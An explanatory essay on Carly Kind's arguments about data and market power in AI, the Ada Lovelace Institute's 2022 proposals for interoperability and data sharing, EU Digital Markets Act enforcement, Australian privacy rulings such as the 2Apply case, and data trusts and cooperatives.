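# Carly Kind on data power and public participation in AI

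## Carly Kind's argument about power in AI, from 2020 to 2026

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence and personal data. She was the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up in 2018 to study how data and AI affect people and society. In February 2024 she began a five-year term as Australia's Privacy Commissioner, the official who enforces the country's Privacy Act. In both jobs Kind has argued that rules for AI fall short if they don't address who holds power over data and markets. She has also argued that the public should help decide how governments and companies use AI.

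Data power is the ability to profit from data and to decide what data to collect, who may use it and for what. Market power is a company's ability to set terms for its users and rivals because they have few alternatives. A platform is an online service, such as a social network or an app store, through which many users and businesses must deal with each other, and a company that runs one may have both kinds of power. The best-known law in this area is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data about them. It is an EU law that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit. Public participation is any method of involving the public in a decision, from surveying people to sharing control with them.

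Kind's views overlap with the institute's publications, but she did not write all of them. Valentina Pavel led the institute's 2022 report on digital power, with Kind as one of several contributors, and a working group under the computer scientist Wendy Hall produced the 2021 report on legal forms for looking after data. Kind's own views are easiest to find in a 2020 essay, her interviews and speeches, and the decisions she has signed as commissioner.

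Kind was interested in power before she worked on AI. Cropp (2024), in *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*, traces this interest to the spread of government surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an early job at a small activist law firm, where she worked on the inquest into an Aboriginal man's death in custody on Palm Island. In 2014 Kind joined Privacy International, a campaign group in London, and helped bring the first case against Britain's intelligence services for breaking the country's surveillance laws. She told Cropp that the case showed her how far the law could change the protection of rights.

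### The three waves of AI ethics

In August 2020 Kind published an essay on the technology news site VentureBeat that divided the history of AI ethics into three waves. Between 2016 and 2019, she writes, various bodies published 74 sets of ethical principles for AI. Kind attributes this to panic. In 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election had made people worry about how Facebook's and Google's algorithms were affecting politics. Policymakers and technology firms turned to philosophers, who tended to repeat the same few concepts and rarely addressed particular uses of AI.

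Kind's more serious complaint is that the philosophers preferred ethics to law, neglected the question of who controls the infrastructure, and mostly assumed that AI would help with whatever problem was at hand. Critics could easily call the whole exercise "ethics washing", a way for large companies to look responsible while delaying regulation. Those companies were also funding universities and civil society groups, which made the charge more believable.

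Meanwhile, computer scientists were trying to build fairness into the models themselves. Kind credits two investigations with showing the need for it. The Gender Shades study found that face-analysis software from Microsoft and IBM made more mistakes on women and people of colour. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Companies also released fairness tools, such as Facebook's Fairness Flow and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

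Kind's central objection in the essay is that this technical work "confines us to thinking only about whether something works" and leaves no room to ask whether it should. The two questions can have opposite answers. If engineers retrain a police facial recognition system on a wider range of faces until it makes errors equally often for everyone, they have solved the problem by the fairness measure. But the police now have a more reliable way to track people, including the minorities whom the system used to misidentify, and the company developing it has a respectable reason to collect more photographs. Kind takes this point from the legal scholar Julia Powles, who wrote that those who fight bias in this way "simply render humans more machine readable".

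The movement that Kind welcomed in 2020 was concerned with power and justice. She cited three events as its results: a Dutch court had shut down an algorithmic system for detecting fraud, the Court of Appeal in London had found police use of facial recognition unlawful, and British school leavers had protested in the streets over their exam results.

The exam case best shows what Kind means by asking whether a system should work. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to produce grades another way. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. A statistical model then fitted that ranking to the grades of earlier pupils at the same school, adjusted for the current pupils' past results. If a school had won no top grades in recent years, its best pupil was unlikely to get one now. Ofqual wanted to keep national results in line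 with earlier years, and by that standard the model more or less worked. It also marked down tens of thousands of school leavers, and within a week the government had gone back to the teachers' grades. Better statistics would have removed some of the errors, but would not have answered the students' complaint that a pupil's grade should not depend on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

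### Does the argument hold up?

Kind is less than fair to the technical researchers, as her own examples show. She counts Amazon's and IBM's decisions to suspend sales of facial recognition among the successes of 2020, and she credits years of campaigning by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. But Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote Gender Shades, the study she uses to illustrate how narrow the technical approach is. Their measurements gave the campaign much of its force.

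Technical researchers also arrived at the "should" question independently. After the COMPAS investigation, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score cannot both correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group and make mistakes equally often in each, unless it predicts perfectly. Somebody has to choose which unfairness to accept, and they cannot derive that choice from a formula. Kind's criticism applies much better to companies, because a firm that can call its product "ethical AI" after enlarging its dataset never has to explain why the product should exist.

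Kind's "waves" are better described as three camps that grew up side by side, one of which was especially successful in 2020. By her own account, the technical work emerged at the same time as the principles, and ProPublica's investigation dates from the first year of her count. Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, which she quotes against technical fixes, came out in 2019. New principles also continued to appear, with UNESCO's 193 member states adopting a set in November 2021.

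It is also doubtful how much the ethics movement contributed to that year's success. The Dutch judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, and the English judges on privacy, data protection and equality law, none of which depended on AI ethics. That does support Kind's complaint that the people writing ethics principles had neglected law.

Kind closes the essay, which is largely about who gets left out, by admitting a failure of her own. At CogX, a large AI conference, the institute had hosted a discussion called "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels" with no people of colour on the panel. Kind writes that critics were right to object, and that Europeans and North Americans cannot define ethical AI alone.

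### The case for public participation

In 2021 Kind made a case for public involvement that was separate from her objection to a few companies holding too much power. Someone can share that objection and still want judges or ministers, rather than the public, to make the decisions. Her case came just after the institute published the recommendations of its Citizens' Biometrics Council, 50 members of the public who had spent part of 2020 discussing biometrics, the technologies that identify or classify people by their bodies or behaviour. In a statement quoted in Research Live's *Stronger regulation required for biometrics*, Kind said that if technologies are to work for people, decisions about them must be "informed by and aligned with public values and priorities".

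A government could meet the "informed by" half of that sentence with an opinion poll. "Aligned with" is a much stronger requirement because it implies that the public's view can rule things out, and Kind did not say who should give way when the public and a government disagree. The statement is also slightly at odds with the essay. She described the council's aim as understanding the conditions for "beneficial, trustworthy and proportionate use" of biometrics, which assumes that such a use exists. The year before, she had criticised early writers on AI ethics for much the same assumption. On its *Biometrics* page, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists "rebalancing power over data and AI" and amplifying people's voices as separate aims.

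### From the institute to the regulator's office

Kind told Cropp that her years in AI policy had convinced her that regulation was a key lever for change, and that she had only ever been among those asking for more of it. "I talk about power all the time," she said in the same interview, six months into the job. She thinks people tick consent boxes because they feel that refusing would make no difference, not because they are indifferent to privacy. She compared privacy to the climate, saying that giving up plastic straws helps a little, but the system will not change until someone goes after the "fossil fuel producers of the digital economy".

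In an interview with the law firm Clayton Utz (2025), Kind went further and said that long documents nobody reads had made consent "essentially meaningless". This is a good reply to the so-called privacy paradox, the observation that people say they care about privacy but accept intrusive terms. If refusing the terms means going without a service that everyone needs, people's acceptance is very weak evidence of what they want.

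On 2 March 2026, Kind (2026) announced in *Handling privacy complaints* that her agency, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), would investigate fewer individual complaints and put more effort into "systemic harms and market practices". Her first reason is that Australians, in her view, expect a strong and visible regulator. Another, closer to her argument about power, is that people cannot complain about harm they don't know about, and much of it now happens out of sight, for instance when companies scrape personal data from websites. She also expects a few large cases to deter many companies, and points to a penalty of A$5.8 million against Australian Clinical Labs and a settlement of A$50 million with Meta.

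Kind acknowledges that under the new approach, some complaints that establish a breach of the law will not be investigated. The agency received 3,295 privacy complaints in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* (2026), and Kind warned that a new one would probably wait six to twelve months before anyone made real progress on it. In *The OAIC's new approach*, privacy consultants Shao and Crompton (2026) called the announcement "an enforcement memo in complaints clothing". In May, Kind described people who complain to her office as having nowhere else to turn, which makes it harder to defend leaving valid complaints uninvestigated. Her answer is to press companies to handle complaints properly in the first place.

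Kind made that remark in an address on 4 May 2026 (OAIC, 2026). She said Australians were already well aware of privacy and needed action, agency and alternatives instead. By action she means that companies should spend real money on compliance and write down their risk assessments before they adopt an invasive technology.

Agency is people's control over information about them. Kind sees it weakening through the training of AI models on personal data, forms that ask for too much information, and tracking pixels, which are small pieces of code that report what visitors do on a web page. On AI training, her office has so far closed one investigation, into the medical imaging firm I-MED, after finding that the firm had adequately removed identifying details from its data. Other cases were still open in May.

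The most ambitious part of the speech is about alternatives. Kind's office had drafted a Children's Online Privacy Code that would let online services collect only the data they strictly need from a child, with all other collection off unless the child turns it on. The draft also bans designs that make children feel guilty for refusing. Kind hopes that companies will find the redesigned services better and that the code will become a "proof of concept" for the whole digital economy. The argument is speculative, as she acknowledges. A company that redesigns a children's service because the law requires it shows that the design is possible, but not that it would make money from adults, and the companies that profit most from data have the least reason to test this.

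### The rental platform case

2Apply is an online form for people who want to rent a home. The company IRE runs it for estate agents, and by March 2025 it had processed more than 8.5 million applications. Renters have to use the platform the agent chooses. On 1 April, Kind (2026) found in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)* that IRE had broken two rules of the Privacy Act.

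One rule allows a company to collect only the personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions, so much depends on how broadly those functions are described. IRE wanted a description broad enough to include managing the later tenancy and improving the form. Kind held that the purpose of collecting information in an application is to process that application. An agent needs to know who the applicant is, whether they can pay and whether they are likely to look after the place. Gender, student status, bankruptcy and visa expiry dates were among the items that were not reasonably necessary for this. Emergency contacts and car details might be useful later, but only from the successful applicant, and IRE was collecting them from everyone who applied.

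The other rule requires a company to collect information by fair means, and Kind considered power in her legal reasoning about it. She noted that landlords and agents have more power than renters, that homes are scarce, and that renters cannot choose the platform. In a survey by the consumer group Choice, 41 per cent of renters said that an agent or landlord had pressured them to use a rental platform. The form stated that more information would "help speed up your application process", and that leaving things out might affect whether the agent thought an applicant suitable. Kind accepted that these statements were not necessarily untrue, but found that they put unfair pressure on people who badly needed somewhere to live. She also objected that renters had to accept direct marketing to apply, a practice known as bundled consent, although she said in the May address that she had not identified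 bundled consent in the case.

On this reasoning, the same form might be lawful in a city full of empty flats. In *Dark patterns in focus* (2026), the law firm Mallesons drew a similar inference, advising its business clients to be more cautious in markets where users have few practical alternatives. In *Data minimisation and dark patterns*, another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, doubted that Kind had given enough thought to how agents choose between competing applicants. An agent with thirty applications wants to find the best applicant, and almost any detail helps. Kind's likely answer, which is in the decision, is that information is not necessary if it is merely helpful or convenient. That is a sound reading of the statute, but it does not tell the agent how to choose.

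Kind gave IRE 60 days to stop collecting ten kinds of information and ordered it to pay for an independent review of the platform. She did not fine IRE. IRE, which had already agreed to drop several questions without admitting fault, has asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision. As far as public reports show, the Tribunal's review was still pending in early December 2026.

The tribunal can uphold, change or set aside Kind's decisions, and it has already overruled her once on an important point. In 2024 she found that Bunnings, a chain of hardware stores, had broken the law by using facial recognition to spot repeat offenders. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) report in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that the tribunal partly reversed her on 4 February 2026. According to the OAIC, the tribunal agreed with Kind about which factors mattered. It also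 agreed that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly about the scanning or to assess the risks. But it weighed the factors differently and held that violence and theft in the stores justified scanning faces without consent.

Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warned in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that other shops might follow Bunnings. Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Her similar decision against Kmart goes before the tribunal in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026).

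### What a privacy regulator can do about power

Kind can open investigations without waiting for a complaint, order a company to stop a practice, and ask the Federal Court for large penalties. Her office also has quicker ways to deal with lesser breaches. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers. A decision against one company can change practices across an industry, and Kind wrote in the rental case that she expected other platforms to change their forms too.

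Money limits what Kind can enforce. When an audience member asked what she would have if she could have anything, she answered "an unlimited enforcement budget". She told Cropp that when funds are short, it is hard to justify test cases she might lose.

The law itself is a more fundamental limit on what Kind can do. She told Clayton Utz that Australia's privacy principles "don't make any value judgment" about which functions are legitimate for an organisation. In 2020 she had complained that technical researchers asked whether a system works and never whether it should. Under the statute she applies as commissioner, she largely has to accept a company's business as given and decide whether it needs the data. She can interpret the company's purpose narrowly, as she did with IRE, but she cannot rule that the business should not exist.

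The public answers the agency's surveys and can comment on a draft code, but it does not share in the decision.

A privacy ruling also can't do much about market power. IRE may have to ask fewer questions, but the agent still picks the platform and homes are still scarce. It is up to competition authorities and parliaments to break up a dominant company or make it exchange data with its rivals. The institute had turned to such measures in 2022, while Kind was still its director.

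## The 2022 report on moving control of data away from large platforms

In November 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (Pavel, 2022), a report on data power and how to redistribute it. The report drew on a working group of academics, lawyers and campaigners, co-chaired by the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission. The group met ten times in twelve months during the pandemic. It looked ahead to 2030 and beyond so that the bills then before parliaments would not limit its ideas, and the institute commissioned outside experts to look for problems. Nobody tested the proposals, and Pavel presents them as provocations that raise more questions than they answer.

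Before the group existed, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Rethinking Data* (2020) had described the use of data in much the terms that Pavel repeats, as exploitative, shortsighted and disempowering. The institute wrote that companies profit from data while society gets little of its value, that governments and regulators have struggled to govern it, and that people have little say over data about them. The document's best evidence is for the last point, and comes from a survey by the think tank Doteveryone. Half of the respondents said they would like to know how companies used data about them but could not find out.

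"Exploitative" is harder to establish because, as Pavel acknowledges, experts disagree about where the profits come from. Some think data lets companies predict what people will do, while others think the advertising market pays well even when the predictions are poor. If the second view is right, giving the data to someone else would transfer less power than the working group hoped.

According to Pavel, only Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have everything they need to offer services that both individuals and smaller firms depend on. Besides data, they have computers, engineers, money and users, and these strengths reinforce each other. The companies use people's activity on their platforms to improve their services, which attracts more people. Their profits let them buy or copy promising rivals and enter new markets. They can also afford to lobby against new laws and delay enforcement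 in court.

Pavel warns that data alone does not explain this power. For example, Britain gave up its first contact-tracing app in June 2020, largely because Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth stopped it from working properly on iPhones. Apple could frustrate the government's plan without data about Britons because it controlled the phone's operating system.

The group settled on four interventions. It said governments should make platforms open and interoperable, take control of data away from dominant companies, support new non-commercial institutions such as data trusts, and give the public a part in technology policy. The first two deal most directly with the platforms.

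### Making services work together

Interoperability is the ability of separate digital services to exchange data and work together. Ian Brown, a specialist in internet regulation, wrote the most detailed part of this proposal.

The weakest form of interoperability is data portability, people's right to move their data from one company to another. The GDPR already grants this right, but Pavel points out that it covers only data people have provided themselves, while the most valuable data is what companies generate about them. The copied data also goes out of date. With real-time access, a person gives one company continuing permission to fetch their data from another. Under Britain's Open Banking rules, for example, a budgeting app can fetch data from a user's bank account.

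Neither of these helps someone whose friends are all on WhatsApp. That person needs messaging apps to share functions, so that a message sent from one arrives in another. Brown would also let people replace parts of a platform, such as the algorithm that ranks their news feed, with a competitor's version.

His mortgage example shows how companies could use data without passing it around. Suppose a lender requires an income of £3,000 a month. An applicant who sends in bank statements also reveals where they shop and whether they gamble. Under Brown's scheme, the lender instead sends a small program to the applicant's bank or personal data store (a service that keeps a person's data and lets them control its use). The program checks the income there in a sealed environment and returns a yes or a no, so the lender never sees the transactions. Somebody would have to limit the questions, because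 a lender that could ask again at £3,100, £3,200 and so on would soon know the exact income.

Brown also paired the sources of platforms' power with remedies, and listed the problems each remedy might cause. Several of the remedies use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or functions from another.

| Source of power | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data about individual customers | Real-time access under the user's control; personal data stores | May encourage companies to collect, share and profile more |
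| Raw data about customers in bulk | Competitors get statistics drawn from the data | Less reason to collect data |
| Statistics about customers in bulk | Competitors can use the models built on them | Less reason to collect data or train models |
| Ability to keep competitors away from customers | Open APIs or standard protocols | Hard to design without letting large firms shut others out |
| Own core services that keep users from leaving | Publicly funded open components that platforms must support | Technically complex; governments may press for surveillance features |

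Brown opposes forcing platforms to give competitors their raw customer data because he worries about privacy. He also accepts that a company that must share what it learns has less reason to pay for learning it. He writes that the overall effect on innovation depends on whether the extra competition makes up for this loss. Part of his aim is to reduce data collection, and he hopes platforms will stop gathering as much data as they can.

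There are also practical reasons for caution. Do Not Track, a signal browsers could send to ask websites not to track a visitor, failed because too few companies adopted it, so technical standards need to be legally binding. More choice may also do little for people with the least money, who Pavel notes are the least likely to switch supplier in Britain's energy market.

### Putting companies' data to public use

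The second intervention is about who benefits from data that companies already hold. Pavel suggests laws requiring companies to share this data for public purposes. A ride-hailing company could release combined, anonymised journey records to help a city plan its roads. A company could instead keep its data but answer approved questions on subjects such as pollution or public health. Or it could let outside researchers examine its algorithms, for example to check how well a moderation system detects hate speech.

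Voluntary data sharing by platforms has a poor record. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to give academics data on the links its users shared, through a Harvard project called Social Science One. Researchers complained of delays and of significant gaps in the data, and Facebook could have stopped providing it at any time.

Pavel also proposes requiring large companies to run public-interest divisions with full access to the companies' computers and models. Regulators would tell each division which datasets to build. A food delivery company, for example, might produce figures to guide nutrition policy. Politicians could not use the results for campaigning. The divisions would spare public bodies from processing huge datasets themselves, but the analysts would still work for the company under scrutiny.

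The "BBC for data" would avoid that conflict. It would be a publicly run competitor to a platform such as a social network, using data that private companies had to share with it. It is modelled on the BBC, a public body without shareholders that competes with commercial channels and supports work that they might not. Pavel admits that people may like the idea but still not switch unless the service is as convenient as the one they use. A public body holding that much personal data would also need strong protection from the government of the day, and the proposal includes little detail on how to provide it.

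The most awkward objection to public-interest divisions is that they would almost certainly require large companies to stay large. Pavel makes the same criticism of existing laws, many of which "tacitly require 'Big Tech' to stay big", and later asks whether data-sharing mandates might do the same. A public-interest division needs a company rich enough to pay for it and large enough for its data to describe a whole city. A city that came to rely on the figures would also have a reason to oppose breaking the company up. Pavel mentions break-ups and public ownership as options but does not develop either.

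The first two interventions also conflict. Brown wants platforms to have less reason to collect data, whereas the sharing mandates are more useful when companies collect more of it. A government could pursue both by requiring companies to share only the data they need for their own services, but then some useful public datasets would never exist.

### Enforcement, lawsuits and independent money

Pavel argues that none of this will work without three preconditions, the first of which is effective enforcement. Half of the EU's data protection authorities had an annual budget of €5 million or less, and 21 of them said they lacked the resources to do their job. Budgets matter, as Kind's wish for an unlimited one suggests, but a regulator also has to be willing to act. In 2018 campaigners complained to the Irish and British regulators, two of the better-funded ones, about online advertising auctions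 that broadcast people's personal data to thousands of companies. After three years of inaction, the campaigners took the regulators to court. The smaller Belgian authority found the practice illegal in 2022.

The second precondition is that people can sue when regulators don't act. The GDPR allows countries to let campaign groups bring cases without a mandate from each person affected. Pavel finds that groups rarely use this route and suggests capping their legal costs. Collective cases suit this kind of harm because it may be too small for any one person to justify a lawsuit, but large when added up across millions of people.

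The third precondition is independence from industry money. Large technology companies sponsor academic conferences, think tanks and university research, which Kind had raised as a problem in her 2020 essay. Pavel acknowledges that such funding doesn't necessarily change anyone's conclusions, but thinks it could weaken independent criticism. One suggestion is to let companies pay into endowments they do not control. Pavel would rule out regular payments for running costs, because they would leave the recipient dependent on further payments.

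### What governments have enacted and enforced

Parts of the programme became law well before 2030. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In 2022, Pavel thought the law did not go far enough. Its main duties began to apply in March 2024, and by April 2026 they covered seven companies and 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission enforces the DMA itself, which avoids the Irish bottleneck.

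In April 2025 the Commission also fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and both appealed. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (Digital Journal, 2026) pointed to the risk of a dispute with the American government, which Pavel's preconditions do not cover.

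The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) has the most detailed figures on the law's effects. The clearest change is that gatekeepers must now ask people before combining their personal data across services, and must offer a version of the service to those who refuse. At some companies more than 45 per cent of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90 per cent do. This supports Kind's view that people accept intrusive terms because they think refusing is pointless, since many people refused when it made a difference.

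Interoperability has achieved less. About 40 outside firms have connected to the gatekeepers' data portability tools. Two small messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket, can exchange messages with WhatsApp. Apple received 102 requests for access to features of its operating systems between May and December 2025, and it has released solutions for 22 requests. Alphabet had received 57 and released none, though it is unclear from the count how many of the requests were reasonable. The Commission decided against extending the messaging rules to social networks for now, partly because a study it commissioned found limited demand. This sets back Pavel's vision of people chatting across rival networks, although it is hard to measure demand for something that hardly exists.

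Small design details matter a great deal. Epic Games found that 65 per cent of people who started to install its app store on an iPhone gave up. After Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, the figure fell to 25 per cent. Some browser makers also reported large gains once phones began to offer users a choice of browser, but these are the companies' own figures, and a small browser can grow quickly without becoming a serious competitor to Google or Apple.

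Some businesses say that the law has hurt them. After Google gave comparison sites more room in its search results, trade associations reported that some retailers had lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid search traffic and some small hotels had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their web traffic or direct sales. If those figures are right, part of the power has moved from one intermediary to another. Apple has also delayed its new AI version of Siri in the EU, and Euronews asked in *The EU’s DMA* (2026) what measurable benefits consumers had received in return. In *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, fairly criticises the evidence because the Commission is assessing a law that it enforces, although Commission staff did report the disappointing numbers.

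Google's search data is the most direct test of Pavel's second intervention, although the beneficiaries are competitors rather than the public. The DMA requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and click on. Google offered a licensed dataset, but the Commission found "no meaningful uptake". On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to share more useful data and to open Android to other companies' AI assistants. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives the deadlines as the end of 2026 for the data and June 2027 for Android. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rivals get daily records and five years' access at cost-based prices, and that AI chatbots qualify as well as search engines.

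Google had wanted to remove more than 90 per cent of unique queries from the data. Rare searches are valuable to a competitor because it can learn from its own users what people want from common ones, such as "weather". Rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia. Brown would have given competitors only statistics. The Commission has gone further, and people's privacy now depends on how well Google anonymises the records.

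The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It gives people and businesses the right to data from the connected devices they use, such as cars and watches, and to pass it to other companies, though not to DMA gatekeepers. It also makes it easier to switch between cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. National authorities enforce it. After little more than a year, it is too early to judge the results. The Act falls well short of Pavel's mandates on public use, because public bodies can demand a company's data only in exceptional situations, such as emergencies.

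Britain chose a more flexible system. A 2024 act lets the Competition and Markets Authority designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for that company. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Designation changes nothing by itself, so for now most of the evidence about what such laws can do comes from the EU.

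### From data to AI models

The institute extended its argument to AI models in 2023, when the British government invited other countries to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Kind was no longer acting as director, and her name is not on either of the institute's main statements. Before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle argued in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (2023) that "safety" should cover structural harms, including the concentration of economic power in a few companies, as well as accidents and misuse. In the longer term, they wanted measures to give competitors better access to models and data, and they wanted countries to cooperate on public institutions to develop AI.

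On 1 November, the summit's first day, the institute and other civil society participants signed a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws first and to keep research for policy independent of industry. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate power further. Like Kind in 2020, they wanted people to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task.

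The remedy of sharing data doesn't carry over to AI as easily as the concern about concentration. Pavel's second intervention rests on the report's premise that "if data is power", giving data to new organisations will shift the balance. But an AI model's abilities depend on computing power and algorithms as well as data, and better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same data and computers. The AI company Anthropic built some of the world's strongest models without owning a search engine or a social network.

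Data still matters because models have to learn from something, and estimates of algorithmic progress often include gains from choosing better training data. A chatbot that answers questions about current events also benefits from good search results, which is why the order against Google matters to AI companies. But a large store of data about users' behaviour, which most worried the working group, is no longer enough to lead in AI, and it isn't essential either.

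Several of the same companies also supply computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud providers, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The European Commission's *DMA Review* lists access to data and dependence on cloud computing among the main concerns about AI. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the DMA. Until a regulator addresses this dependence, a start-up that obtains Google's search records will probably still have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to use them.

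## Data trusts, data cooperatives and data-sharing contracts

The third intervention in Pavel's report was to create non-commercial institutions that could take over some of the large companies' power over data. Wendy Hall's working group had already described three legal forms for such institutions in *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), published jointly by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council, which advised the British government. Data stewardship is the responsible management of data on behalf of the people it concerns. A data intermediary is any third party that manages data users' access to people's data.

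The project grew out of a review of the AI industry that Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government in 2017. They proposed "data trusts", by which they meant any trustworthy arrangement for organisations to share data. Lawyers later asked whether actual trust law could serve this purpose, and people still use the term in both senses.

### Why one person cannot bargain

Few people can negotiate with a large company over data. The working group blames this partly on consent forms, for much the same reasons Kind later gave as commissioner.

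Much of the harm comes from many small uses of data added together, so better consent forms would not solve the problem. A person's shopping records, location and reading habits may each reveal little, but a company that combines them can infer things the person never agreed to disclose.

RadicalxChange, a non-profit whose ideas the working group summarises, gives an economic reason why one person's refusal to share data achieves so little. Much of what that person's data reveals can also be learned from other people's data, so a buyer can always find a cheaper seller, and the price falls towards zero. The combined data is still valuable, but the company that combines it keeps nearly all of the value. People would have to refuse together to have any bargaining power.

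The GDPR also requires companies to assess risks and build in protection before they ask for consent. The working group says that widespread failure to comply adds to the imbalance, so part of the remedy is to enforce existing law.

| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Data-sharing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | People's data rights, or the benefit of those rights | Members' data | Data that organisations already hold |
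| Who decides | Trustees, within the trust's stated purposes | Members, or a board they elect | The organisations, often through an independent data steward |
| Who owes a duty | Trustees owe loyalty to the people they represent | The board must follow the cooperative's rules and the law | Each party owes the others what it has agreed to |
| If someone breaks it | A court can step in | Members can replace the board or go to court | Other parties can sue or cut off access |

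### Data trusts

English trust law goes back to the Crusades. A landowner leaving to fight would transfer his estate to someone else to manage, and when he came home, the two sometimes disputed who owned it. The Court of Chancery sided with the returning crusaders, treating the caretaker as a trustee, who holds property for the benefit of another person, the beneficiary.

A trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries. An ordinary company can pursue its own interests within the law and its contracts, but a trustee cannot. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, if beneficiaries complain, the trustee has to prove that it acted loyally. This would help people who cannot see what happened to their data. A court can also supervise the trustee and intervene on grounds of fairness, which is hard to reproduce in a contract. But somebody has to notice a problem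 first, and the working group does not explain how beneficiaries would spot a bad deal among many complicated ones.

It is not clear that people can put data rights into a trust. The obvious candidates are their GDPR rights to see, delete or move data about them, but experts disagree about whether people can transfer these rights to someone else. The EU's draft Data Governance Act stated that people could not confer or delegate them to a data cooperative. The final version, from 2022, describes them as personal rights that people cannot waive. The act does not apply in Britain, but British courts would interpret much the same rights.

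The property lawyer Ben McFarlane suggested a way to set up a data trust without transferring rights. A person declares that they hold a right on trust for the data trustee. They keep the right, but the data trustee gets the benefit of it and must use that benefit as the terms of the data trust require. The working group concluded that data trusts were feasible even if people cannot delegate their rights. That seems optimistic, because a company facing thousands of such requests would have good reason to challenge the arrangement in court.

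Legislation would be a safer route. California law lets people appoint an authorised agent to make requests for them, and the consumer group Consumer Reports has built an app, Permission Slip, that makes such requests.

The working group invented Greenfields High School to show how a trust might work. The school uses an online learning platform to set homework and track pupils' progress. Pupils want to know what data the company behind the platform collects and how long it keeps that data, and parents want assurances about how the company uses it. The school wants to keep records for years and compare its results with those of other schools. The company wants data to improve its product.

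Pupils and parents at several schools place their data rights in a trust. The trustee negotiates terms of service for all of them with the company that holds the pupils' data, and can use their rights to access and move the data as leverage. Suppose the company wants to keep test scores for ten years. It can easily ignore one parent who objects. The trustee, however, can object on behalf of every family and demand copies of all the pupils' data for the schools to take to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to compromise. Much of the pressure comes from the schools, though, because they are the company's customers and could threaten to leave even if there were no trust.

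The example also has a built-in conflict of interest. The trustee owes loyalty to the pupils and parents but sits on the board that oversees the group of schools, and one aim of the trust is to help schools evaluate their software. If pupils want their records deleted and the school wants to keep them, it is hard to see how the trustee can be loyal to only one side.

Nobody has worked out how to pay for trustees. If a trust charges companies for access to data, it earns more by approving more uses, which is a bad incentive for a body set up to protect people. Public funding would avoid this, but a government that paid for the trust might want access to the data too. The working group also asks whether governments might enrol people in trusts by default, as with pensions.

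### Data cooperatives

In a data cooperative, members pool their data and control its use together, usually with one vote each. British law does not prescribe a legal form, so founders can register a cooperative society or set up a company. Members do not have to rely on a trustee's loyalty, but they must keep track of how the cooperative is run. They usually also need contracts or company law to enforce particular rights.

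The Good Data was a British cooperative that collected its members' internet browsing data, made it anonymous where possible, and sold it to data brokers and advertising platforms. Its software also blocked other companies' trackers. It did not collect data from visits to health, political or sexually explicit sites. The profits went towards running the system and loans in developing countries, which members helped to choose.

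The Good Data, a cooperative that aimed to correct the imbalance of power between people and platforms, no longer exists. It applied to cancel its registration in September 2019, saying that it had attracted too few members. It had also relied on the Chrome Web Store to reach its members, but Google rejected its software, and the cooperative didn't have the money or staff to build a replacement.

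The working group found little evidence that data cooperatives would grow large. People have to care about the problem, see a cooperative as the answer, trust the one on offer and understand the choices it gives them. Solving one of these difficulties can make another worse. For example, a professional board saves members the work of managing data, but then they have to trust the board.

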